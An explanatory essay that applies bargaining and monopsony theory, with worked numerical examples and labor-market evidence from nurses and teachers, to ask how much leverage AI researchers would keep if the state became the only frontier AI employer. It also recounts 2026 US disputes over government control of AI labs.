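# Could AI researchers still threaten to leave if the state were the only frontier AI employer?

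## What it means for the state to be the only frontier AI employer

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In December 2026 private companies do that work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold a clear lead in the United States, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies compete for researchers, so a researcher who thinks the pay is too low, or who objects to what customers may do with a model, can resign and join a competitor.

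Managers know this, so the possibility gives researchers some influence even when few of them leave. But that influence depends on there being a competitor. Some politicians and writers now want the US government to own all or part of the AI companies, and the government has already begun to decide when the companies may release their models. If one government controlled all frontier AI work, a researcher who objected to something might still be able to quit, but would have no other frontier AI job to go to. How much influence would that researcher still have?

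The economics is easier to see in a more ordinary job, such as nursing in a town with two hospitals. A nurse at one of them thinks the night shift has too few staff and asks for more. If the hospital refuses, the nurse can take a job at the other without moving house. That second job is the nurse's outside option, the best thing a person can do instead of staying in the present job. The hospital's outside option is the best it can do without this nurse, perhaps hiring from an agency or closing some beds. If the second hospital shuts, the nurse's contract and skills are unchanged, but quitting now means a long commute, a move to another town or a different occupation. The surviving hospital has a monopsony, a labor market where one employer, or very few, can set terms because workers have few alternatives. It can hold down wages, and it can also ignore the complaint about the night shift at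 less risk to itself.

The usual names for the nurse's two options, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving an organization, and voice is trying to change it from within. Hirschman saw that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but that when leaving is very easy, the people who care most may go early instead of staying to complain. Losing the second hospital therefore weakens the nurses' voice by weakening their threat to leave, but may also strengthen it by keeping the dissatisfied nurses there.

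Departures have shaped the AI industry from the start. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) recall in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that developers who feared what existing companies would do with AI founded OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. But Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman (2026) recounts in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. Moving to the competitor was never much of an option for someone who objects to both companies, so a state takeover would take less away from them than from someone willing to work for a rival.

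### Three forms of state control

Nationalization means the state taking ownership or effective control of frontier AI development. It could take at least three forms, each with a different legal employer.

The government could run a single project itself. Researchers would then be legally employed by the state, on public pay scales. Schneier and Sanders propose something close to this if investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic. They want the government to turn the companies into federal agencies and bring the highest salaries into line with the civil service.

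In a contractor-run laboratory, the state owns the site and pays the bills, but a company or university runs the laboratory and is the legal employer of its staff. Most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories work this way. So did wartime Los Alamos, where the University of California employed civilian scientists under a contract with the Army. Yet people who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" often seem to have a government agency in mind. Schneier and Sanders combine the two arrangements, since they also want the research side of the companies to resemble national laboratories, most of whose staff are not civil servants. The distinction has some effect on pay, because civil-service scales do not bind a contractor, though the government reimburses the wages and can limit what it will cover.

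The companies could also stay privately owned and keep signing the employment contracts while taking direction from the state. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* compares this arrangement to the defense industry, with private owners who depend on the government, staff with security clearances, mandatory reporting, and government priority in a crisis. The article rates this arrangement the most likely outcome in the United States.

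A researcher's ability to leave depends less on who owns the laboratory than on whether any independent employer remains. An independent employer is one that can hire people without the state's permission, decide what to pay them, and refuse a use of its models that the state wants. If the government took over OpenAI and left the rest of the industry alone, OpenAI's researchers could still go to Google DeepMind, and the government would have to take that into account in how it treated them. Schneier and Sanders rely on this when they write that employees unhappy with civil-service pay are free to leave, provided that some private laboratories survive and can still afford to pay much more. The proviso matters because, if the same market collapse had also closed the other laboratories, those employees would have nowhere to go.

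Conversely, a country can have several employers but no real choice among them. Five contractor-run laboratories are five legal employers, but if one ministry pays for all of them, caps their salaries and picks their projects, a researcher gains little by moving between them. Private laboratories under state direction are harder to classify, because researchers may be able to bargain over pay but not over how their work is used. Such companies might still bid against each other for talent, so a researcher who wanted more money would keep a good outside option. But if the state required every company to accept the same military uses, a researcher who objected to those uses could not avoid them by changing companies, and would in that respect face a single employer.

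Partial state ownership can have the same effect. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the libertarian-leaning R Street Institute, describes this proposal and opposes it. The companies would remain separate, but if the government's shares carried votes, it would have strong influence over all of them and could discourage them from hiring each other's staff. A small stake in one company would not give it that influence.

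### State control in December 2026

The United States has not nationalized any frontier AI lab, and several still compete. But two episodes in 2026 gave the government more say over what they do.

One was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for classified work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted contractors to permit "any lawful use". Amodei said officials threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets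 the government direct private industry for national defense. Anthropic refused, and the government applied the label. In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei maintained that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and left most of the company's business unaffected.

Courts have ruled both for and against the Pentagon. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge struck down the blacklisting and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal rule. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that this decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems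 and barring it from defense work. The majority held that officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks they considered authorized. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably grant one, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

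It matters for the researchers that a company stood between them and the state. Anthropic could refuse, lose one customer and carry on, and employees who agreed with the refusal did not have to refuse on their own. In a single government project, the same disagreement would be between staff and their own employer. Competition also helped the government. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, so the Pentagon had an alternative supplier too and used it.

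The other episode began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected organizations. On June 2 President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that a mandatory scheme would have needed statutory authority. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and its public version, Fable. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes an unprecedented demand for US approval before foreign nationals could use either model. Anthropic withdrew both, and they returned on July 1.

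OpenAI responded at once, launching GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners, as the government had requested, instead of openly, as it had planned. It then waited until July for clearance to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Critics had already complained, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the June decision rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered. Congress may replace the framework with something firmer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of the bills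 would require approval before any advanced model's release.

A government that approves releases controls the product but doesn't decide where researchers work. Companies remain free to hire whom they like and to outbid each other, but they all now need the same office's approval to release a model. A researcher who thought the government had cleared a model too early would find that a rival company's models had gone through the same office.

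### How likely nationalization is

People who write about nationalizing AI mostly argue over whether it should happen, and fewer predict whether it will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would gather frontier AI work into one national project as its military importance became clear. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, told a technology conference in early 2026 that an industry that took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would be nationalized. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Karp and Altman both run companies with a large stake in the outcome. Both remarks appear in Wilkins, *Insiders Afraid the Government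 Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

The Cairo Review gives the most detailed forecast, in which government control escalates in stages. The government first demands information about models and computing clusters, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and then draws the laboratories into classified work and directs part of their capacity. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs. The events of June 2026 would fall in the second stage. The escalation could speed up if a model has plainly dangerous abilities, officials learn of a major advance too late, the military comes to depend heavily on the models, or China makes a breakthrough.

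The Cairo Review argues against expecting a sudden takeover, citing unresolved questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, and how closely the laboratories' business is tied to cloud computing, energy contracts and consumer products. These are good reasons to expect delay but weaker reasons to expect that a takeover will never happen, because a government that believed a rival was about to build a decisive weapon would accept severe disruption. Much of the disagreement about how likely a takeover is depends on whether officials will come to believe this about AI, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

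Political support for some form of public ownership has broadened. Trump spoke in June of making AI companies "a partnership in this revolution", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, and officials have held early talks with companies about federal stakes. Ackerman goes much further and wants the government to seize the companies without compensation. Opponents also come from different camps. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that outright ownership and equity stakes would replace competition with political judgment, while Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacks Republicans for embracing what they used to condemn. A federal stake in several competing companies, the version with the most support inside the administration, would largely preserve researchers' outside options unless the government used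 its shares to coordinate hiring.

Researchers' conduct could make a state takeover more or less likely. The Cairo Review warns that if employees revolt against defense work, officials "will not necessarily wait for the market to resolve the problem" and will look for legal powers instead. China's government has more means of compelling its AI companies than Washington does, but the Cairo Review expects it to steer them without seizing them, partly because a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

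## Working out what a threat to leave is worth

A government that fears losing its best researchers has a reason to pay them well, and perhaps to listen to them. The strength of that reason depends on what the researchers would have if they left and what the government would have without them. Economists usually begin with a formula that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who asked in 1950 how two people would divide the gains from a deal.

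Nash assumed that both people were rational and equally skilled at bargaining. He proposed that they would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, measuring each person's gain from what that person would have with no deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's 1989 survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, calls this the leading solution to bargaining problems.

For a researcher and a laboratory, let y be the value of the researcher's output and b the researcher's outside option. The laboratory's counterpart to b is its replacement value, r, which is what it could still get from the position, through other staff or AI systems, if the researcher left. The researcher gains pay − b from a deal and the laboratory gains y − pay − r. The product of the two is largest when they are equal, so each side gets half of the joint gain, y − r − b, on top of what it would have had anyway.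 Real bargainers are seldom so evenly matched, and economists therefore add a number β, between 0 and 1, for the share of the joint gain that goes to the researcher:

pay = b + β(y − r − b)

The replacement value is what the firm has left after paying the replacement. Miklánek's lecture slides, *Game Theory*, describe a worker who can generate 30 euros an hour for a firm and has another offer at 10. If the worker refuses, the firm can hire someone less productive, who generates 15 and will accept 5, so r is 10. If the worker and the firm had equal bargaining power, they would settle on 15 euros an hour. If the worker had twice as much as the firm, β would be two thirds and the wage about 16.70.

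### An example in millions of dollars

Suppose a researcher produces $10 million of value a year, the laboratory could still get $3 million a year from the position without that person, and the two bargain on equal terms (β = 0.5). These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. All later amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

If a rival laboratory offers 6, the joint gain from staying together is 1 and pay is 6.5. If the rival disappears and the best remaining job is outside frontier AI and worth 1, the joint gain grows to 6 but pay falls to 4. If leaving also costs the researcher 0.5, perhaps through months without work, the outside option is worth 0.5 and pay falls to 3.75. If the outside option is still worth 1 but AI systems improve until the laboratory could get 8 without the researcher, pay falls to 1.5.

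Losing the rival cost the researcher 2.5, half of the fall in the outside option. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) point out in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that the most common theories of bargaining give this same ratio. An extra dollar in a person's outside option adds fifty cents to their share, and an extra dollar in the other side's outside option takes fifty cents away. The improvement in AI systems raised r by 5, so it cost the researcher another 2.5.

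A second employer also gives the researcher some protection against replacement. If r were 8 and the rival still offered 6, the two sides would get a combined 14 by separating, compared with 10 by staying together, so the researcher would move and get 6. This protection may not last, because a rival with equally good AI systems would soon cut its offers.

Of these numbers, β is the hardest to estimate. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied bargainers who take turns making offers and want to settle because they are impatient or because the talks might collapse. As those pressures become very small, the result approaches Nash's solution. When the pressure comes from impatience, the more patient side does better. A researcher who discounts the future at twice the employer's rate gets a third of the joint gain, which would cut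 pay under a single employer from 4 to 3. Governments can usually wait longer than people with mortgages, but a government that believes it is in a race with another country may be less patient than its staff.

### From pay to a demand about use

A researcher may want something other than money, such as the employer's promise not to let a model select targets without human approval. Suppose for now that pay stays at the level already agreed, and that the researcher threatens to leave unless the employer makes this promise.

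The threat is credible only if the researcher would rather leave than stay after the employer refuses the demand. An opponent can dismiss any other threat as "mere bombast", in the words of Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein. A researcher who stays keeps the salary but has to do work that he or she objects to, and one who leaves gets b. So the researcher will leave if he or she would take a pay cut of more than pay − b to avoid that work.

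A credible threat can still fail if the employer would rather lose the researcher than agree. Agreeing might mean losing a contract or accepting a weaker weapon. If the researcher leaves, the employer loses y − r − pay, the profit it makes on that person beyond what a replacement would bring. The employer gives way only if agreeing would cost it less than that.

| Situation | b | r | Pay | Researcher would leave if the demand is worth more than | Employer gives way if the demand costs less than |
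|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival offers 6 | 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single employer; other jobs worth 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Single employer; leaving also costs 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Single employer; AI can do most of the work | 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the rival disappears, both thresholds rise from 0.5 to 3. The researcher now has more to lose by quitting, so fewer threats to quit are credible. But the employer also loses more when the researcher quits, because it was paying 4 for a person worth 7 more to it than the replacement. A demand worth 1 to the researcher that would cost the employer 0.3 succeeds while the rival exists but fails under a single employer, because the researcher wouldn't quit over it. A demand worth 8 that would cost 2 fails while the rival exists, because the laboratory would let the researcher go, but succeeds under a single employer,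 which would do better to give way.

Hospitals and schools may already be in this position. In *Labor Market Monopsony*, Kline (2025) notes that nursing and teaching, two standard examples of markets with few employers, have long histories of complaints about staff shortages. One of his explanations is that an employer who pays workers less than the value they add makes money on each one, and so wants to hire more than will come at that wage.

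In the last row of the table, the researcher has so little to lose that he or she could credibly threaten to quit over almost anything, but the employer would also lose little, because AI systems can do most of the researcher's work. The thresholds match within each row only because β is 0.5. Someone who has bargained hard over salary has less bargaining power left for anything else. For example, when r is 3, a researcher with a β of 0.75 would earn 5.5 from the single employer, would leave only over a demand worth more than 4.5, and would win only if the demand cost the employer less than 1.5.

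### Raises, rivals and bluffs

An employer who receives a credible threat can offer money instead of agreeing to the demand. Suppose the demand is worth 4 to the researcher and would cost the single employer 2. A raise of slightly more than 1 would be cheaper and would also keep the researcher, because pay of 5 less an objection worth 4 leaves the same 1 as the outside job. Since the single employer pays so little already, it can afford a raise of up to 3, while the laboratory with a rival can afford only 0.5. Much of what researchers could extract from a single employer would therefore come as money and leave the use of their work unchanged.

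Raises do not always work. If the objection were worth 8, keeping the researcher would take a raise of 5, which is more than the researcher is worth to the employer. A state laboratory bound to civil-service pay scales may also be unable to offer a raise, so it would have to change the use or lose the researcher. Fixed scales would therefore hold down a researcher's pay but might strengthen a demand about use.

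The comparison so far also leaves out where the researcher goes. A researcher who joins a rival takes ideas and experience along, which may harm the old laboratory further. At unchanged pay, the laboratory loses 0.5 plus that harm, so the departure would be a bigger loss than one from the single employer if the harm exceeded 2.5. If both sides had foreseen the harm when they settled the salary, it would have to exceed 5, because half of it would already be in the researcher's pay. For people with valuable ideas, having a rival to join probably makes the threat both more credible and more damaging. The single employer has more to lose only when the person leaving knows little that would help a competitor.

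Employers cannot see how much a demand matters to a researcher, so they may give in to a bluff or dismiss a sincere threat. One remedy is for researchers to make it painful to back down. If a researcher has publicly promised to resign over some use, and breaking the promise would cause embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 1, the single employer has to take seriously any demand worth more than 2 instead of 3. Thomas Schelling, in his classic 1960 study of such commitments, stressed how hard they are to make in earnest. They can also lead to deadlock when both sides make them, as in a model by Vincent Crawford that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe. In that model, making it more painful to back down need not make deadlock less common.

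Researchers can also show that a threat to leave is serious by holding out. In some of the models in the same survey, one side does not know how much the other loses from delay, and a bargainer who loses little shows it by waiting. A researcher might refuse the disputed work for a month, which someone with a lot to lose would be unlikely to risk.

### When an outside option makes no difference

Used this way, the Nash formula counts every dollar of the outside option, even if it is a job that nobody would take. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, called that treatment naive. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, gives the example of an academic economist who is bargaining with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The first university has to match the offer, but does it have to pay more?

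Suppose the researcher and the employer have 10 to divide, take turns making offers, and lose equally from delay. Let δ be today's value of a dollar that arrives one round later. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 solution, whoever makes the first offer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), which is about 53 percent if δ is 0.9. That share gets closer to half as the rounds get shorter, so with quick offers each side gets about 5.

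If the researcher also has a job offer worth 1, threatening to take it has no effect, because the employer knows the researcher would get about 5 by continuing to bargain. But if the offer is worth 6, the researcher would take it over 5, so the employer has to pay 6. It need not pay more, since the researcher can't do better elsewhere. Bargaining theorists call this the outside option principle: an option affects the deal only if it is better than what its owner would get by continuing to bargain. Cutting the researcher's outside option from 1 to 0.5 would therefore not change the deal.

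The principle applies to the employer too. If replacing the researcher is worth 3 to the employer, that option has no effect, because the employer gets 5 by settling. If it is worth 8, the researcher's share falls to 2.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that the right approach depends on how talks might fail. Somebody may walk out, an outside event may end the talks, or they may simply drag on. They argue that Nash's formula should start from what the two sides receive while the talks drag on, adjusted for the chance that an outside event ends them. The option of walking out then only sets a minimum on what each side will accept. In talks between a researcher and a state laboratory, a security scare or a change of minister might be the outside event, leaving the researcher with the job worth 1 and the employer with its replacement value of 3. If the chance of such an event is negligible,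 pay is 5. If that chance is the only pressure to settle, pay is 4, as in the first calculation. If the yearly chance equals the rate at which both sides discount the future, pay is 4.5.

In the same survey, the starting point for negotiations over pay during a strike is what each side lives on while the strike lasts. A dispute over how an employer uses a model can also drag on, but meanwhile the researcher usually keeps drawing a salary and the employer keeps using the model as it likes. That suits the employer unless the researcher stops doing the work.

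Pay is also a poor guide to researchers' bargaining power over how AI is used. If the outside option principle holds, a researcher whose outside option falls from 1 to 0.5 still earns a salary of 5, but would lose 4.5 by leaving instead of 4. A rule that made leaving slightly harder could therefore weaken a researcher's threat to resign without changing their pay.

So far the rival's offer has been fixed, but the researcher usually has to bargain for it too, which complicates the principle. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers, one who values the good at h and one who values it at a lower figure, l. The principle predicts a price equal to the larger of h/2 and l. If the seller is a researcher worth 10 to one laboratory and 6 to another, and no replacements are available, the predicted pay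 is 6. If the second laboratory valued the researcher at 5 or less, its presence would not affect the predicted pay, which would be 5.

That prediction holds if nobody's behavior depends on how earlier talks went. Abreu and Manea show that if behavior can depend on earlier talks, any price between h/2 and h is possible, which here means anything from 5 to 10. Prices fall below 6 when everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after talks fail, so the buyers hardly compete. Prices rise above 6 when the better buyer accepts a bad offer because refusing would send the seller into a long and fruitless round of talks with the other buyer. Abreu and Manea rule out the low prices by assuming that a buyer's relative chance of a deal does not jump after a failed negotiation, and the high ones by assuming that the seller never opens talks hoping they will fail. For researchers, the low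 prices look like the more realistic danger. They could arise among laboratories that answer to one ministry, if nobody expected staff to move between them.

### What people do in bargaining experiments

Laboratory evidence favors the outside option principle over the simple Nash formula, with some reservations. In the 1989 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, the principle predicted outcomes well compared with the usual method. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a computer-based experiment with 210 people, nearly all students, in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to chat and agree on how to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. The researchers varied how productive each person's hens were, how much tax each person paid, and what each would get if the pair failed to agree.

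Equal earnings were the most common result. On average, though, the rule that came closest to the agreements was "deal me out", another name for the outside option principle. Under this rule, people divide the money equally unless one of them would do better with no deal, in which case they choose the division nearest to equal that leaves that person no worse off than having no deal. Nash's solution fit the agreements poorly. Some people accepted an equal split even when it left them with up to 44 percent less than they would have had without a deal, but few did when it would have left them with at least 62 percent less.

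In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment, *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, people also settled closer to equal shares than theory predicts, because they responded only about half as strongly to changes in their fallback. At half the predicted response, the researcher would be paid 4.5 under a single employer instead of 4. In the 2017 experiment, where people earned their fallback through a dull task, they used their position almost fully only if they could negotiate freely and one side's fallback was worth more than half of the total. A researcher with a rival offer of 6 out of 10 has such a fallback, and so does an employer who could get 8 without the researcher. The employer's case suggests that norms of fairness would give researchers little protection once AI systems could do most of their work.

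In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) report data that largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Many bargains were wasteful, and people with no outside option asked for more than the theory predicted. Behavior still tended to differ when the predictions did, so the theory was right about direction more often than about amounts.

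Most of these participants were students dividing small sums with a stranger in the same position. An employer and a researcher are not in the same position, and a researcher who can't see how much value he or she creates doesn't know what an equal share would be. The pull toward an even split is therefore probably weaker outside the laboratory. In the example, the researcher gets 1 less without the rival under the outside option principle and 2.5 less under the Nash formula. The evidence doesn't show where between those figures a real case would fall.

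### When the employer sets the pay

Many employers announce a wage instead of bargaining with individuals, and people take it or go elsewhere. In the textbook competitive market this does workers no harm because, as Milton Friedman argued, they are protected by the other employers they could work for. Naidu and Dube (2024), in *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, quote Friedman's argument and dispute how well it describes real labor markets, where changing jobs takes effort and people want different things from a job. Employers therefore have some power over wages even in a large city with many firms.

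How much they have depends on the labor supply elasticity to the employer, ε, which is the percentage change in the workforce when pay changes by one percent. Consider an employer deciding whether to raise everyone's pay by one percent. The raise costs one percent of the wage for each person already there. It also brings in ε percent more people, and on each of them the employer makes the difference between what the person adds, the marginal product, and the wage. The employer stops raising pay at the point where the cost and the benefit are equal, which gives

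pay = marginal product × ε/(1 + ε)

People are paid ε/(1 + ε) of what they add, which is 80 percent if ε is 4 and half if ε is 1. The rest is the markdown. Kline notes that Joan Robinson, who developed the theory of monopsony in 1933, called this fraction the exploitation index. What a person adds, their marginal product, is what the employer would lose without them. For the researcher in the example, that is nearer to 7 than 10, so pay would be about 5.6 or 3.5 rather than 8 or 5. Even a single frontier employer would face some elasticity, because people can leave the field or never enter it. Economists estimate ε from how hiring and quitting respond to pay.

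In Kline's basic model, the employer knows the general spread of its workers' outside options but not any particular person's, so it pays everyone the same wage. If that wage is 5.6, someone with an offer of 6 leaves, even though the employer would have gained by matching the offer. A colleague with hardly any alternatives also earns 5.6, because others might leave. An individual threat to quit is worth nothing in this model. Researchers' bargaining power depends on how many of them, including those who never complain, would leave if pay or conditions got worse.

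A state laboratory with public pay scales would resemble this model, and a director's negotiation to keep one famous scientist would be closer to Nash's. The two can overlap. Kline describes employers who commit to a maximum wage and then bargain with individuals below it. They choose that maximum by the same formula as a posted wage. Both formulas may understate what a government would pay, because the employer in the monopsony model maximizes profit, whereas a ministry may care more about filling its posts than about paying as little as it can.

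A say over how one's work is used resembles what economists call an amenity, a feature of a job that people value apart from pay. Naidu, Dube and Adam Reich argue that a monopsonist will provide too little of an amenity that workers want more when their wages are higher. They asked Walmart employees to choose between hypothetical jobs, and found that fair treatment and predictable schedules mattered more to people at higher wages. If well-paid AI researchers likewise care more about how their work is used, a single employer would tend to offer them less of a say as well as less money. This evidence is only suggestive, because an hourly worker's concern about schedules is very different from a researcher's objection to a weapon.

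### Researchers who do not work for the money

Putting a price on a threat to leave may seem odd. Many AI researchers took their jobs because they believe in what the laboratory is building, or fear what would happen if someone else built it first, and they do not haggle over salary. Naidu and Dube, with Reich, stress that meaning and a sense of purpose matter to workers, which gives this objection some support.

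The formulas can also include things other than money. Kline counts leisure and the amenities of other jobs as part of the outside option, and a sense of mission can be counted the same way. Suppose a job outside frontier AI pays 2, but the researcher would give up 1.5 a year to stay at the frontier. The outside option is worth 0.5, and the Nash formula gives pay of 3.75. A colleague who did not care about frontier work would have an outside option of 2 and earn 4.5, so the employer keeps an extra 0.75 because the first researcher cares about the work. While rival frontier employers exist, that researcher can change jobs and keep doing frontier work. Leaving a single employer would mean giving up that work, so the people who love frontier research most could lose more from a state takeover than those who work mainly for the pay.

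Some researchers may refuse to do certain things whatever the salary. Their threat to leave is always credible and no raise will keep them, but the employer still has to decide whether losing them would be worse than agreeing to their demands. If AI systems could do most of their work, a government could respect their objections, accept their resignations and continue without them.

Other researchers care less about their own part in a project than about its effect on the world, and for them leaving may achieve very little. Suppose a researcher values stopping a weapon at 4, but only 1 of that comes from distaste for working on it. If a replacement would continue the project, the researcher gains only 1 by quitting. That is enough reason to leave for a rival employer if the researcher loses only 0.5 by moving. Under a single employer the researcher would lose 3 by leaving, so they will stay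 and argue against the weapon from inside, and the director will know they are unlikely to quit.

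## Estimating how much power an employer gains when rivals disappear

No country has put all its frontier AI researchers under one employer, so evidence on how far such an employer could hold down pay must come from other occupations. Economists have studied nurses, teachers and baseball players when an employer changed its pay, or when workers gained or lost the chance to move to a competitor. They usually try to estimate ε, the labor supply elasticity to the employer, because the markdown formula converts it into the share of workers' output that they receive as pay.

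### When one employer changes its pay

To estimate ε, economists look for pay changes that someone outside the workplace imposed for unrelated reasons, because simply comparing pay and staffing across employers does not reveal it. A growing hospital may raise pay and hire more nurses, while a hospital in an unpleasant place may pay well and still be short of staff.

Congress imposed a pay change on the hospitals of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the US agency that treats military veterans. Until 1991 the VA paid nurses on a national scale. Its starting wage in Milwaukee was $11.65 an hour, slightly above the $11.20 average at other hospitals, but in San Francisco it paid $14.00 while its competitors paid $16.30. VA hospitals had trouble filling jobs, especially in expensive cities. The law then tied each hospital's pay to local wages. Hospitals that had fallen behind raised pay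 at once, and the rest froze it until local wages caught up.

*Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs, 2010) compared staffing and pay in 1990 and 1992 at 155 VA hospitals and 1,179 other hospitals within 60 miles of a VA hospital. When a hospital's pay rose by 10 percent relative to its two nearest competitors, its nursing staff grew by between 0 and 2 percent, so ε was about 0.1. If a VA hospital raised pay by 10 percent, competitors within 15 miles raised theirs by only about 2 percent, and those 15 to 30 miles away by about 1 percent.

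An ε of 0.1 would mean that nurses added about ten times as much value as they earned, which Staiger and colleagues think is too high because people take time to change jobs and the data stopped in 1992. They also work out the opposite extreme, in which every nurse would eventually leave a hospital that paid too little. Such a hospital weighs the money it saves now against the staff it will lose later. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, it pays nurses about two thirds of the value they add.

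That correction assumes that the nurses have other hospitals to go to. A single frontier AI employer could underpay some researchers for their whole careers without losing them. If its staff were as slow to respond as the nurses, they would get less than two thirds.

The estimate of 0.1 may also be too low for other reasons. VA hospitals may have offset part of the raise with less flexible schedules, and the data covered starting pay, which rose faster than the pay of senior nurses. An earlier study estimated ε for nurses at about 1.3 over one year and 3.9 over three, and another, in California, estimated it at between 29 and 56. Staiger and colleagues think both studies overstated it, but the rise from 1.3 to 3.9 shows how much the estimate depends on the period measured.

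The VA is also an example of a government employer with a fixed pay scale. Other hospitals outbid it for nurses, and Congress eventually changed the law. If the VA had run every hospital in the country, it would have lost only the people who left nursing or never trained for it because of the low pay, and Congress would have had less reason to act.

Norwegian schools give some idea of how much it matters whether people can leave for a similar employer nearby. National bargaining set teachers' pay according to experience and education, but schools in the three northernmost counties that had suffered severe teacher shortages paid certified teachers about 10 percent more. The rules for this premium changed twice, so many schools gained or lost it within a few years. Falch (2010), in *The Elasticity of Labor Supply at the Establishment Level*, followed 565 schools from 1995 to 2001. A school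 could hire someone without a teaching certificate only if no certified teacher applied, so at schools with uncertified staff, the number of certified teachers employed was also the number willing to work there. A 10 percent premium raised that number by about 14 percent, which makes ε about 1.4. Most of Falch's other methods gave estimates between 1.0 and 1.9.

Some of the extra teachers came from neighboring schools. Falch estimated that if schools with half of an area's pupils paid 10 percent more, they would gain about 13 percent more teachers and the other schools would lose about 4 percent. If every school in the area paid 10 percent more, the number of teachers would rise by only 9 percent. So ε is about 1.65 for one school acting alone and about 0.9 for all the schools in an area acting together. By the markdown formula, a profit-seeking employer would pay teachers 62 percent of the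 value they add if it ran one school, and 47 percent if it ran them all.

The estimated loss to neighboring schools is imprecise and could be zero. But a state that employed all frontier researchers would be like a single employer running every school, and even 0.9 may be too high for it, since teachers could also move in from other areas. On the other hand, most schools had the premium only briefly. A permanent difference in pay would probably have attracted more teachers, since few people move house for a bonus that may end the next year.

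*Monopsony in labor markets* (Manning, 2021) concludes from the accumulated evidence that employers have considerable power over pay. But Manning has also argued that the figures for the nurses and the Norwegian teachers are too low to be right. According to a literature review from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington, his reasons are that the periods were short, that it was unclear whether the raises would last, and that employers can change how hard they recruit as well as what they pay, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of pay on staffing.

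### When employers merge or stop bidding

A hospital merger removes a competing employer but can leave the jobs where they are. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, Prager and Schmitt (2021) studied 84 US hospital mergers between 2000 and 2010, each the only one in its area to reduce local competition. They compared 569 hospitals in these areas, most of which were not part of the merger, with 819 hospitals in areas that had no mergers. They found slower wage growth only where a merger greatly reduced competition for staff and the staff had skills specific to the industry.

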